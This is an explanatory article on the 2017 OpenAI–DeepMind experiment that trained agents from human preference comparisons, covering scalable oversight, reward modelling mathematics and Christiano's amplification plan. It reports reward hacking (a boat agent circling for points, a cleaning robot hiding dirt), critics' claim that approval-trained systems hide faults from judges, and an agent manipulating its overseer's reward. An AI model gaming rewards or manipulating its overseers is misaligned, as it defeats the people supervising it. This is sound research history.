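# The 2017 experiment on learning from human preferences as a first test of cheap human oversight

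## The experiment and the problem it addressed

In June 2017, researchers at two AI laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind, reported that they had trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without writing any code that defined a backflip. A person watched pairs of short video clips of the robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, repeating this about 900 times. This took the person less than an hour, while the robot got about 70 hours of practice, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), in a simulator that ran much faster than real time. By the end, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

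The backflip was the best-known of a larger set of trials. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) also trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the score from the agent and using human choices instead. Hired contractors judged most of these standard tasks, but the researchers judged the backflip themselves, so the famous figure of 900 choices comes from people who knew the system well.

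### Rewards, and why they are hard to write

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, which researchers call an agent, acts in an environment such as a game or a physics simulator, one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation (the picture on the screen, say, or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions which lead to high reward become more likely. The quantity to maximise is usually a discounted sum,

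r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number slightly below one, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

The reward function is the rule that computes those numbers, and a programmer normally writes it. In a video game, the reward is usually based on the score. The agent learns about its task only through this function, so if the function is wrong, the agent learns the wrong behaviour.

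Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described such a mistake in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that a high score would go with good racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could steer in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players. The learning algorithm had worked as intended, and the fault lay in the reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on the measured reward but fails to do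 what the designers wanted.

For a boat race one can imagine a repair, such as points for distance covered along the course. For many other tasks it is hard to know where to begin. The backflip is a useful case because the OpenAI team also tried to write a reward for it by hand. The formula they published amounts to

reward = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s),

where b is the speed of backward rotation, h the robot's height, v a measure of how hard the joints push in the direction in which they are already moving, and s the speed of backward sliding. Writing it took two hours, about twice as long as the human judging. The robot did flip, but by OpenAI's own account much less elegantly than the one that learned from a person's choices. Nothing in the ordinary idea of a backflip fixes those four terms or their weights.

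Demonstrations offer another way around the problem. An algorithm can copy a person who performs the task, or infer from the performance what reward the person seems to be pursuing (inverse reinforcement learning). But both methods need someone who can perform the task, and people cannot easily demonstrate movements for a body with many joints and a shape unlike their own. They can often recognise a good movement, though. Clark and Amodei had already suggested in the boat-racing post that a very small amount of human evaluation might have kept the agent from going around in circles.

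### An oversight problem

The obvious way to use human evaluation, having a person watch the agent and score everything it does as the reward, would have taken too much human time. Deep reinforcement learning systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and the person would have had to sit through all of it. Christiano and colleagues thought the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude before anyone could train such systems with human feedback.

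A year earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had named this difficulty "scalable oversight". It was one of five research problems the paper set out concerning accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. Christiano and Amodei were among the paper's six authors. The problem arises when the designer knows the right objective, or can at least evaluate it, for example by asking a person, but doing so often during training is impractical. The agent then has to extrapolate from a few samples, and may do so badly.

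"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the running example of a robot that cleans an office. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray cellphone. It could check by asking the people in the office whether they have lost anything, but not after every action. The full objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. In training, the designer has to use something easier to measure, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained on that alone can do well by covering the dirt up. Scarce oversight makes reward hacking worse because it pushes designers towards convenient measures like the one that went wrong in the boat race.

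Amodei and colleagues proposed studying the problem through semi-supervised reinforcement learning, their term for a setting where the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes but researchers still grade it on all of them. An agent that ignored the episodes where it doesn't see the reward would learn very slowly, so the challenge is to use those episodes to learn almost as fast as if it saw every reward. One approach in the paper is to train a model to predict the rewards the agent doesn't see. The agent might also request rewards for the moments from which it would learn most.

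The experiments they suggested began with simple balancing tasks, with the reward visible on a random tenth of episodes, and then moved on to Atari games. The next step would be a task with a more complex reward, perhaps robot locomotion, in which a person might provide the rewards directly if learning needed little enough data. The 2017 study includes most of these elements: a model that predicts reward, queries about the cases where the model is least certain, Atari games, simulated locomotion and a human source of reward. The main difference is that the person compares two clips instead of giving a numerical reward.

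This was an oversight experiment in the 2016 sense of the term. It tested how high an agent's feedback efficiency could go, meaning how much useful behaviour it could learn per unit of human judgement. The paper's abstract describes the work in the same terms, claiming a reduction in "the cost of human oversight" large enough to make the approach practical for the most advanced reinforcement learning systems of the day.

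The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since shifted. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used the term for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. This definition no longer centres on expense, because a person with unlimited time might still be unable to tell whether the work is good. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, uses the term to cover both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating behaviour so complex that people struggle to judge it at all. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) still quotes the 2016 and 2022 definitions one after the other.

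The older problem also remains. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), DeepMind researchers argued that even if people, with AI help, could judge whether any given action of a very powerful system was acceptable, judging every action in training would cost too much. Cheaper but less accurate AI judges would have to cover the rest.

OpenAI described the backflip as simple to judge but hard to specify, and most of the other tasks in the 2017 experiment were of the same kind. Almost anyone can see whether a robot has landed on its foot. An experiment on such tasks can show a great deal about how much human judgement is needed to train a system, but very little about what to do when that judgement fails.

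### The experiment, its authors and its forerunners

The system ran three processes at once. In the first, the agent acted in its environment and adjusted its policy to maximise reward. In the second, the software showed a human overseer pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's recent behaviour, and the overseer marked one as better, called a tie, or said that the two were impossible to compare. In the third, a separate neural network, the reward model, trained on the accumulated comparisons to predict how much a person would like a given behaviour. Its predictions served as the agent's reward, in place of any score from the environment. As the agent's behaviour changed, the software sent new clips to the overseer, and the reward model changed with the new comparisons. Christiano and colleagues described the design as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves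 it. This separation saves human time because a person gives only a few hundred or a few thousand answers to train the reward model, which takes little compute to run and scores everything else the agent does.

Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei of OpenAI wrote the paper with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. They posted it as a preprint in June 2017. DeepMind announced the work on 12 June in *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), which presented it as the first result of a collaboration between the two organisations on technical AI safety. OpenAI announced it a day later, and the paper appeared that December at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

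The basic idea was not new, and Christiano and colleagues did not claim it was. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a human trainer give an agent numerical rewards while watching it play Tetris. The agent learned to predict the trainer's rewards and chose the actions that it predicted would earn most. By its third game, it was clearing more than 50 lines a game on average. *APRIL*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), started from swarm robotics, where an expert often can't write a reward function or demonstrate the behaviour but can still rank what the robots do. Two years later, in *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues reduced the user's part to judging pairs of solutions that the computer proposed. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli had asked for preferences between short stretches of behaviour in 2012, but the answers came from a statistical model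 rather than people. Christiano and colleagues claimed scale as their contribution. Akrour's group had worked with small discrete problems and with movements in four degrees of freedom, and had assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Wilson's group also relied on hand-coded features. The 2017 system handled simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom, and in the Atari games its reward model worked from the screen image without hand-coded features. Akrour's group had asked people to compare whole runs. Using short clips helped the 2017 team collect roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort.

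### Three views of its worth

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) defined amplification as making a stronger overseer by letting a person consult several copies of the current AI system while working on a problem. The next version of the system then learns from that team's answers or judgements, and the cycle repeats.

Christiano saw the 2017 experiment as groundwork for amplification, in which a person consults a team of AI assistants before each verdict. This takes even more resources than a person judging alone, so amplification needs a way to learn from few verdicts. On this view, backflips and Atari games mattered mainly as practice for tasks that no unaided person could judge.

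Other people value the method on its own. It lets designers convey a goal they can recognise but cannot write down, which is useful even if amplification never works.

Some AI safety researchers argue that training a system to please human judges can hide its faults without removing them. They also argue that the method made AI products more useful and profitable, and so sped up the arrival of the dangerous systems that safety research was meant to prepare for.

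These views differ on four questions. The first is whether the experiment made human oversight cheap in general or only for games and simple simulated bodies. Christiano's hopes and the practical case for the method both depend on the answer. The second is whether anyone can trust a judge who sees a second or two of behaviour and decides in a few seconds more, once an agent has trained hard to win that judge's approval. The critics' charge that the method hides faults depends largely on this. The third is what to make of the method's spread from Atari games to commercial chatbots, which supporters can cite as proof that it is useful and critics as proof that it does harm. The fourth is whether amplification followed. This matters mainly for Christiano's view of the experiment as groundwork, which would be hard to defend if amplification did not follow, though the practical case could still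 hold.

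## How the system learned from comparisons

The three processes of the 2017 system ran asynchronously. The agent kept practising while people were still answering, and each batch of new answers changed the agent's reward mid-training.

### The policy, the clips and the answers

The reward model produced a number at every step, as a game or simulator normally would, so Christiano and colleagues could use existing learning algorithms, mostly with settings that had already worked on the same tasks.

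For the Atari games, the researchers used advantage actor-critic (A2C). A2C trains a second predictor, called the critic, alongside the policy to estimate how much reward will follow from the current situation. It makes actions more likely if they turn out better than the critic's estimate and less likely if they turn out worse. For the robots, they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in a single update. Both are policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise expected reward. The researchers preferred these methods because the reward kept changing as the reward model learned, and policy gradient methods had worked with changing rewards before.

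The researchers had to adjust one part of TRPO, the entropy bonus, which is a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. They did this because a policy that has settled on one way of moving rarely explores others, and a revised reward may favour one of them.

The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and about 1.7 seconds for Atari. When clips were very short, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. For longer clips, judging time grew in proportion to length, and the team looked for the shortest clips for which this was true. The two clips in a pair usually began in different situations, because the researchers did not assume they could set the environment to any state they liked. One clip might show a ship in open space and the other a ship under fire.

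The software stored each answer as the two clips plus a pair of weights, μ₁ and μ₂. The weights were 1 and 0 if the person chose the left clip, 0 and 1 if they chose the right, and one half each if they called it a tie. The software discarded pairs that the person could not compare.

The reward model then trained on the stored answers. For the robots it was a small network with two layers of 64 units. For Atari it was a convolutional network, a type suited to images. It took the last four frames of the game at 84 by 84 pixels and output one number.

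### From choices to rewards

A person judges a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues connected the two by assuming that the choice depends on the sum of the step-by-step rewards over each clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the reward model's sums for the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

This formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Only the difference matters here too, so sums of 3 and 2 give a 0.73 probability that the first clip is preferred, as do sums of 103 and 102. Timing within a clip doesn't affect the probability, so a point scored in the first half-second counts the same as one in the last.

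Training adjusts the reward model to make the answers people actually gave as probable as possible. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss, which adds up

−(μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂), where P₂ = 1 − P₁,

over all stored comparisons. In the example, a person who chooses the first clip adds −ln 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss. A person who chooses the second adds −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training responds by narrowing the gap between the two sums or reversing it. A tie adds 0.81, and this would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the sums were equal, so ties carry information as well.

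The reward model needs many comparisons to learn which moment in a clip led people to prefer it, because a single comparison doesn't identify that moment. In Pong, for example, if people keep choosing clips in which the ball passes the opponent's paddle, whatever else the clips contain, the simplest way to fit their choices is to give high reward to frames where the ball goes past.

The formula has a weakness when the sums lie far apart. It then treats a contrary answer as almost impossible, yet people sometimes press the wrong key or look away, however obvious the better clip is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. Half of those random answers go to each clip, so the prediction becomes

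P₁′ = 0.9 × P₁ + 0.05.

The 0.73 in the example drops to 0.71, and no prediction can rise above 0.95 or fall below 0.05. For close comparisons this makes little difference. When a person picks the clip that the model rates far lower, it matters a great deal:

| Gap between the two sums | Loss from one mistaken label, plain formula | Loss with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
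| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 3.00 |

Under the plain formula, the loss from a mistaken label keeps growing with the gap between the two rewards, and training can reduce it only by bringing the rewards of clearly good and clearly bad behaviour closer together. With the allowance for random answers, the loss levels off at about 3. At that point it hardly changes with the gap, so the mistaken label barely affects the reward model. The drawback is that the model also learns little from a correct answer that strongly contradicts its predictions.

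### Additions to the basic method

A network with thousands of adjustable weights can memorise 700 comparisons without learning anything that applies to new ones. To guard against this, the researchers trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the stored comparisons. They sampled with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. They then rescaled each model's output separately and used the average of the three as the agent's reward.

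For each model, the researchers also held back about 37 percent of the data (a fraction 1/e) from training. They used ℓ₂ regularisation, a penalty on large weights that pushes a network towards smoother and simpler functions. They adjusted the strength of the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training data. A higher ratio is a sign of memorising, and a lower one suggests that the penalty is too strong.

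The researchers also used the three models to choose which pairs to show people. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it would show, had each model predict the human answer to each pair, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If all three models already agree about a pair, a person's answer will probably add little information. Christiano and colleagues called this selection method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be to the agent. When they removed components one at a time, they found that choosing by disagreement worsened performance on some tasks.

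The rewards also needed a fixed level and scale. Both clips in a comparison have the same length, so adding 5 to the reward at every step raises their sums equally and leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't determine whether a typical step is worth −5 or +5. The researchers shifted the rewards to average zero and gave them a constant spread before passing them to the policy. For Atari, they chose a spread that let them keep the learning settings they used with the game's real score.

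The timing of the questions involved a trade-off. The agent needs a reasonable reward from the start, or it may learn a bad policy that it can't later unlearn. But it also reaches new situations as it improves, and early comparisons say nothing about those. A quarter of the robot comparisons, and the first 500 in each Atari game, therefore came from a policy that had not yet learned anything. In Atari the reward model went through its first comparisons 200 times before the agent began to train. After that the rate of questions declined. For the robots it was proportional to

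2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000),

where T is the number of steps so far. The rate halves by step two million and falls to a tenth by step 18 million. Atari followed a similar curve with five million in place of two. With real people the schedule was only approximate, since contractors worked at uneven hours.

In the Atari games, the reward model trained by cycling continuously through only the latest 3,000 comparisons. A full run with human feedback used 5,500, so the oldest 2,500 had dropped out by the end. This was meant to give enough weight to new answers, which concerned the agent's current behaviour. Agents whose reward model had seen only early comparisons sometimes learned bizarre behaviour.

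### Keeping the task out of the environment

The experiment could test learning from human choices only if the agent had no other way to find out the goal. The standard versions of these tasks reveal the goal in several places. Atari games show the score on the screen, and a reward model given the screen image could learn to read it, so the researchers covered the score with a black patch in all seven games. They also hid the count of remaining enemy ships in the shooting game BeamRider and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro.

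The end of an episode can also, less obviously, give the agent information about the task. A simulated robot's run normally stops when the robot falls over. If the reward is positive on average, falling ends that reward, so the agent learns to stay on its feet even if nobody has expressed a preference about falling. The researchers removed these early endings and added a penalty for falling to the task's true reward, which the agent could learn about only through comparisons. In Atari, the game still restarted after the last life, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that a game had ended, which in effect turned play into one continuous game.

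The usual robot rewards include a penalty for large forces at the joints. Judges cannot see those forces in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty from the true score.

The contractors, by contrast, knew the goal in some detail. Their general instruction was to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only what they saw in the clips. For the Atari tasks, they first played each game for five minutes. When comparing clips, they were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so the number of lives it had left and the level it had reached did not matter. They were to count a clip as average play if the agent was already dead when it began, and as definitely bad if it showed the agent dying.

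A short guide for each task followed. In Pong, knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle was good and missing it was bad. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, the first priority was that its centre should move to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, being near the target for a while and then far away was worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. This ranking fits a penalty that grows faster than the distance. If the penalty is the squared distance, for instance, one moment at distance 1 and another at distance 3 add up to 1 + 9 = 10, while two moments at distance 2 add up to 8.

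The researchers had told the contractors roughly what the hidden reward measured, so the contractors' choices conveyed that goal rather than their own tastes. The results on the standard tasks therefore show that comparisons can teach an agent a known goal, but they provide less evidence about whether people without such instructions would convey a coherent goal at all. The backflip comes closer to testing this, although the researchers themselves judged it.

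### Why comparisons and not scores

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for the robots and for new behaviours such as the backflip. Asking people to rate each clip from 0 to 10 would have been simpler in one respect, because the reward model could have learned to predict the ratings directly.

Christiano had already explained why this might be so in a post on a blog about controlling AI, preserved on Arbital as *Optimizing with comparisons*. He describes someone who has to rate an action between 0 and 1. How good the action seems depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done, and the rater often can't judge it in isolation.

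Useful scores also have to be both sensitive and consistent, and these demands conflict. If every clumsy early attempt at a backflip scores 0.1, the agent has no reason to prefer the slightly less clumsy ones. But a difference between 0.12 and 0.13 means something only if the rater applies exactly the same standard to both attempts, perhaps days apart. Finer distinctions are harder to keep consistent, and noise in the scores can hide the small differences from which the agent should learn. A direct comparison avoids this problem because the rater sees both attempts together. Christiano expected the advantage to be largest early in training, when all the outputs are bad, and named learning from human feedback as the most important application.

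A person's comparisons may not add up to a ranking. Someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no best option. Christiano addressed this by treating comparison as a two-player game. Each player proposes an option, and the player whose option the judge prefers wins what the other loses. Each player can look for a strategy that does as well as possible against the strongest reply, the minimax equilibrium. In this example, if the preferences are equally strong, the equilibrium is to choose A, B and C a third of the time each, because any fixed choice would lose to one of the others.

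The equilibrium guarantees that no rival reliably outperforms any option it uses. For any such option x and any rival y, there is always some plausible third option against which x does better than y does. Christiano thought this modest guarantee was good enough for most of the uses he had in mind, even if judges say only which option is better and not by how much. The method is also easy to implement, since one learning system can play both sides.

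The 2017 system did not use this solution. Bradley-Terry gives every clip a single number, so it can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If the data contains equal numbers of those three answers, the best fit gives all three clips the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either answer for each pair, even though every answer was predictable. The advantage of the single number is that it provides the reward for each step that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needs.

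A group's preferences can also be circular when each person's are consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), which worked out the game approach for language models, gives an example with three options and three types of people. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. In the population as a whole, the second option beats the first, the first beats the third and the third beats the second, each by about two to one. A system that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward will always produce the first option if the type that prefers the second to the first is slightly rarer than the others, and always the second if that type is slightly more common. The game's equilibrium stays close to an even mixture in both cases. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found circular preferences in real human data, but also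 notes a drawback of the game approach, which is that the policy has to randomise where no option has majority support.

Assuming that all labellers shared a single ranking was a small risk in 2017. Several contractors sometimes labelled the same run, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that inconsistency between them had reduced performance somewhat. But the contractors all worked from the same guide, and with an instruction like "move to the right as fast as possible" they could rank any two clips by speed. The assumption is stronger where people want different things, as they do with answers to open questions.

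### Do people judge a clip by its summed reward?

The 2017 model of human judgement combines Bradley-Terry with the assumption that people value a clip by the sum of the rewards within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) disputed this assumption with the example of two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because it contains no penalty and the second contains a small one, but most people would surely prefer the second.

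Knox and colleagues proposed that people respond to regret, a measure of how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Where actions have certain results,

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end)),

where R is the summed reward in the clip and V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation. Suppose that an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both sum to −2, so the 2017 model expects people to be indifferent. The two steps towards the goal have zero regret. The two steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

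To test this, the group taught online workers a delivery game on a grid, with rewards expressed in dollars, and asked them to compare short clips of driving. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured how well each model predicted the choices with the same cross-entropy loss as above, where giving each clip a 50% chance scores 0.69 and lower is better. The summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the clip that ended in a better position relative to where it began.

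The regret model predicted people's choices clearly better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicted them closely. Regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 0.57 on (geometric) average, against 0.54 for summed reward. With large sets of human preferences, both models led to near-optimal driving, but with small sets regret did so more often.

The 2017 contractors also had different instructions. They were to judge only what they saw and ignore how the agent had got there, which is close to asking for summed reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether such wording works in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the later name for this family of methods.) One group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?" and another saw "Which path has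 better immediate outcomes?" The second question moved choices only slightly towards summed reward, and each group had just nine people. Training people to add up rewards had a clearer effect. But when trained people moved on to an unfamiliar game, their choices fitted the summed-reward model less well than untrained people's choices fitted the regret model.

The 2017 instructions therefore probably made the contractors fit the assumption better, but not completely. The original results weakly suggest this, since contractors judging Enduro tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, although the game gives points only for passing it.

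*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, reported a different kind of departure from summed reward. Five volunteers compared clips with each clip's summed reward shown above it as a guide for close calls. In one type of comparison, most of them still chose the clip with the lower sum, because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This doesn't settle the dispute, since it may only mean that people value grace and the programmed reward doesn't include it. A reward model could learn to score grace at each step and still sum the scores. Knox and colleagues had avoided that ambiguity by teaching people the reward first.

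To judge accurately by regret, a person has to know what the best possible play would have been. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argued that people judge instead by what they believe the particular agent can do. For example, a fast road along a cliff edge is a good choice for an expert driver but a terrible one for a learner. They showed 46 people a video of a simulated car driving well and another 46 a video of it crashing, then asked both groups to compare fast driving with cautious driving. Those who saw the crashes favoured caution slightly more, but neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

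As a remedy, they suggested collecting preferences during training and continuing to show judges how the agent currently behaves. The 2017 system already did much of this, because its clips always came from recent behaviour. *SP3O* (2026), a method that learns from clip comparisons without a separate reward model, takes a middle position between summed reward and regret. It assumes only that judges can tell how the behaviour they are shown is likely to continue, which they can learn by watching.

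*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offered an explanation for why the 2017 method worked even if the summed-reward assumption describes people poorly. The reward model can learn any step-by-step quantity whose sums account for people's choices. If people judge by regret, that quantity is the advantage of each action, meaning how much worse it is than the best action available, with zero for the best. The system then gives the agent these numbers as though they were rewards. An agent that maximises them ends up with the same best policy as under the true reward. It may even learn faster, because the numbers show immediately whether an action was good, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the consequences.

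This is exactly true only if the best action in every situation scores zero. Comparisons don't guarantee that, because they don't determine the overall level of the rewards. The level matters in a task that can end early. An agent that receives −1 per step hurries to the goal, while one that receives +1 per step avoids it forever. Knox and colleagues found that agents trained on such misread rewards could become arbitrarily biased towards or against ending a task. If some loop of actions earned a positive total, the best policy was to repeat it indefinitely, much as the boat did in CoastRunners.

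The 2017 agents avoided this problem because Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from the episodes to stop information leaking in. Knox and colleagues suggested that the wider practice of fixing episode lengths may exist partly because the summed-reward model performs so badly without it.

The dispute also affects how to read some of the 2017 results. Besides the runs with human judges, Christiano and colleagues did many with a synthetic oracle, a program that answered each query by picking the clip with the higher true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) rejects simulating people this way, citing the 2022 findings, and compares whole runs instead of clips. An oracle that adds up rewards satisfies the reward model's central assumption by construction, so the learning problem is cleaner than it is with human judges. The oracle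 can also be less informative than a person, because it rates two clips equal when neither contains a point scored, while a person can often see which player is about to score.

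## The view that it was a first step toward amplification

Christiano says he first wrote about training AI from human evaluations in 2015, two years before he joined OpenAI full time. His writing from before June 2017 is the best evidence of what he wanted from the experiment, because he didn't yet know how it would turn out. He explained his motives most fully in 2023, when the method was already used in commercial chatbots and some safety researchers had begun to argue that it did more harm than good.

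### Costly feedback as an obstacle

Christiano described the basic problem in *Efficient feedback*, an undated post on Arbital. He must have written it before the experiment, since he treats the central idea as untried. In image classification, he noted, people can label a set of photographs once, and researchers can train any number of models on those labels. Judgements of a system's behaviour can't be reused this way, because they don't cover the new behaviour that appears as the system learns or when researchers train a different one.

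His example is a program that answers questions. Researchers could train it on human-written answers, but then every other answer would count as equally wrong, however good it is. The program would also learn to answer as a person would, even where plain, mechanical wording would be clearer or where it should admit that it doesn't know. Scoring the program's own answers avoids both problems but requires new scores throughout training.

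To reduce the human effort required, Christiano proposed training an evaluator to predict people's ratings and using its predictions to train the program, with both learning in parallel. He thought the idea was straightforward but suspected that it would be hard to make it work well. He also suggested asking people mainly about the most informative cases. He left open whether the evaluator should predict scores or comparisons, but he saw an advantage in comparisons because the standard can rise as the system improves, and nobody has to adjust a scale. The 2017 system had all of these features, and its reward model served as the evaluator.

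He gave two reasons why this mattered for keeping AI under control. First, he thought that methods with more human involvement tended to be safer, so making that involvement cheaper would make them more competitive. Second, the expense was already stopping researchers from trying such methods at all. For instance, he wanted systems that could explain their own decisions, but he knew of nobody who had used supervised learning to train one, and he thought the cost of human feedback was a main reason.

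This post makes the broader argument that cheap feedback would make possible a whole group of methods that need a lot of human judgement. It does not mention amplification.

By January 2017 Christiano had a particular method in mind, which he sketched in *Scalable AI control*, the slides of a talk (Christiano, 2017). An expert first trains a weak agent. The expert and agent then work together, taking longer but reaching better decisions than the agent could alone, and the process repeats. Christiano wanted an aligned version, one that does what people want, of whatever kind of AI turned out to work. It should cost little more than the ordinary version, because developers would otherwise be tempted to skimp on alignment. One slide shows the first lines of a computer program, including a function named "hopefully_aligned_agent" whose contents are given only as three dots.

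A slide near the end lists what was still missing. The expert had to be able to train a weaker agent, and the learning had to be robust, so that the agent would not behave badly in unfamiliar situations. The agent also had to learn from a mixture of cases with and without human feedback (semi-supervised learning). Finally, the expert and agent together had to outperform the agent alone while remaining aligned. The 2017 experiment bears on the expert's ability to train an agent and on learning from sparse feedback, but it did not include amplification, the last requirement.

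Another set of slides from that month, *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (Krakovna, 2017), summarised Christiano's approach as using semi-supervised learning to rely less on humans, which suggests that this part of the programme was the easiest to convey. Viktoriya Krakovna worked at DeepMind and later read a draft of the experiment's paper.

On 6 February 2017 Christiano described robustness, reward learning and amplification as separate areas of research. He used city planning to explain why reward learning alone would not be enough. A system can learn from people's ratings to produce plans that sound good to them. To produce plans better than any person could judge, it would need another source of feedback, and building cities to see which ones work would cost billions of dollars. Amplification had to provide that feedback another way. He wrote that almost nobody was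 working on it and that he had no idea how hard it was.

He mentioned under reward learning that he was "currently working on a project in this area". The preprint appeared four months later, so this project was almost certainly the 2017 experiment. He therefore classed the experiment under reward learning, and not amplification, while it was under way. In his scheme it supplied a part that amplification would need and was not a small version of amplification itself.

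### The plan of March 2017

On 19 March, less than three months before the preprint, Christiano explained how the parts of the plan would fit together. The plan concerned model-free reinforcement learning, the kind used in the 2017 experiment, in which an agent does not learn to predict how its environment will respond. He wanted agents that performed as well as the best available while remaining "benign", meaning roughly that they did not work against the people they served.

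The procedure starts with a trusted human expert, H, who is too slow and expensive to control an agent's every action. Instead, reward learning turns H's judgements into a reward function, and an agent, A, trains on it. A is fast and cheap, but Christiano expected it to handle only tasks that H could do and that the learning algorithm could also master, so A is weaker than H. If A then oversaw another agent, that agent would be weaker still, and each further round would lose more ability.

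Amplification is meant to reverse the loss. H gets an hour to make a decision and may consult A thousands of times. Christiano wrote the combination as Hᴬ. It needs thousands of times the resources that A does, but it should decide better, because H can give A many small pieces of work and combine the results. Hᴬ then becomes the overseer, and its judgements train a new agent, A⁺, which runs as fast as A but is more capable. H then works with A⁺, and the process repeats.

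Amplification on its own would produce a capable system too slow to use, so every round needs reward learning to turn that system back into a fast one. The 2017 experiment tried out the reward learning stage with an unaided person as the overseer.

The case for safety is an induction. If the overseer is benign, and reward learning and robustness both work, the agent it trains is benign. If the agent is benign and amplification works, the person and agent together are benign too, and they can oversee the next round. Christiano acknowledged that he hadn't formalised either claim. He also warned that an agent might be benign only with high probability, and that the chance of failure might grow exponentially over the rounds.

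For every level of ability below the highest, amplification must also be able to lift some agent from that level to a higher one. Otherwise, the process stalls at the level it can't get past, however many rounds follow.

Christiano doubted that anyone would train a long series of separate agents. He thought it more practical to train a single agent, with copies of it helping the overseer during training. But the agent could then influence the reward function so that it rewards further manipulation. To counter this, he suggested that the overseer sometimes decide without the agent's help or consult an older version of it. The 2017 system would have suited the single-agent version quite well, since it collected judgements throughout training.

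He thought there was perhaps as much as a 50 percent chance that this basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art model-free agents. Robustness was his largest technical doubt. He also expected trouble with AI that plans using a learned model of the world, which the strategy did not cover. In the same text, he wrote that he had recently prioritized implementing these ideas over further conceptual work, because he thought the field would now benefit from evidence about what worked in practice. This is the clearest statement from before the experiment connecting his practical work in early 2017 to amplification.

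### What the plan could afford

An amplified overseer is expensive by design, so Christiano worked out how much the whole scheme would add to the cost of ordinary training. His formula was

overhead = training slowdown + (overseer calls per agent call × overseer cost relative to the agent).

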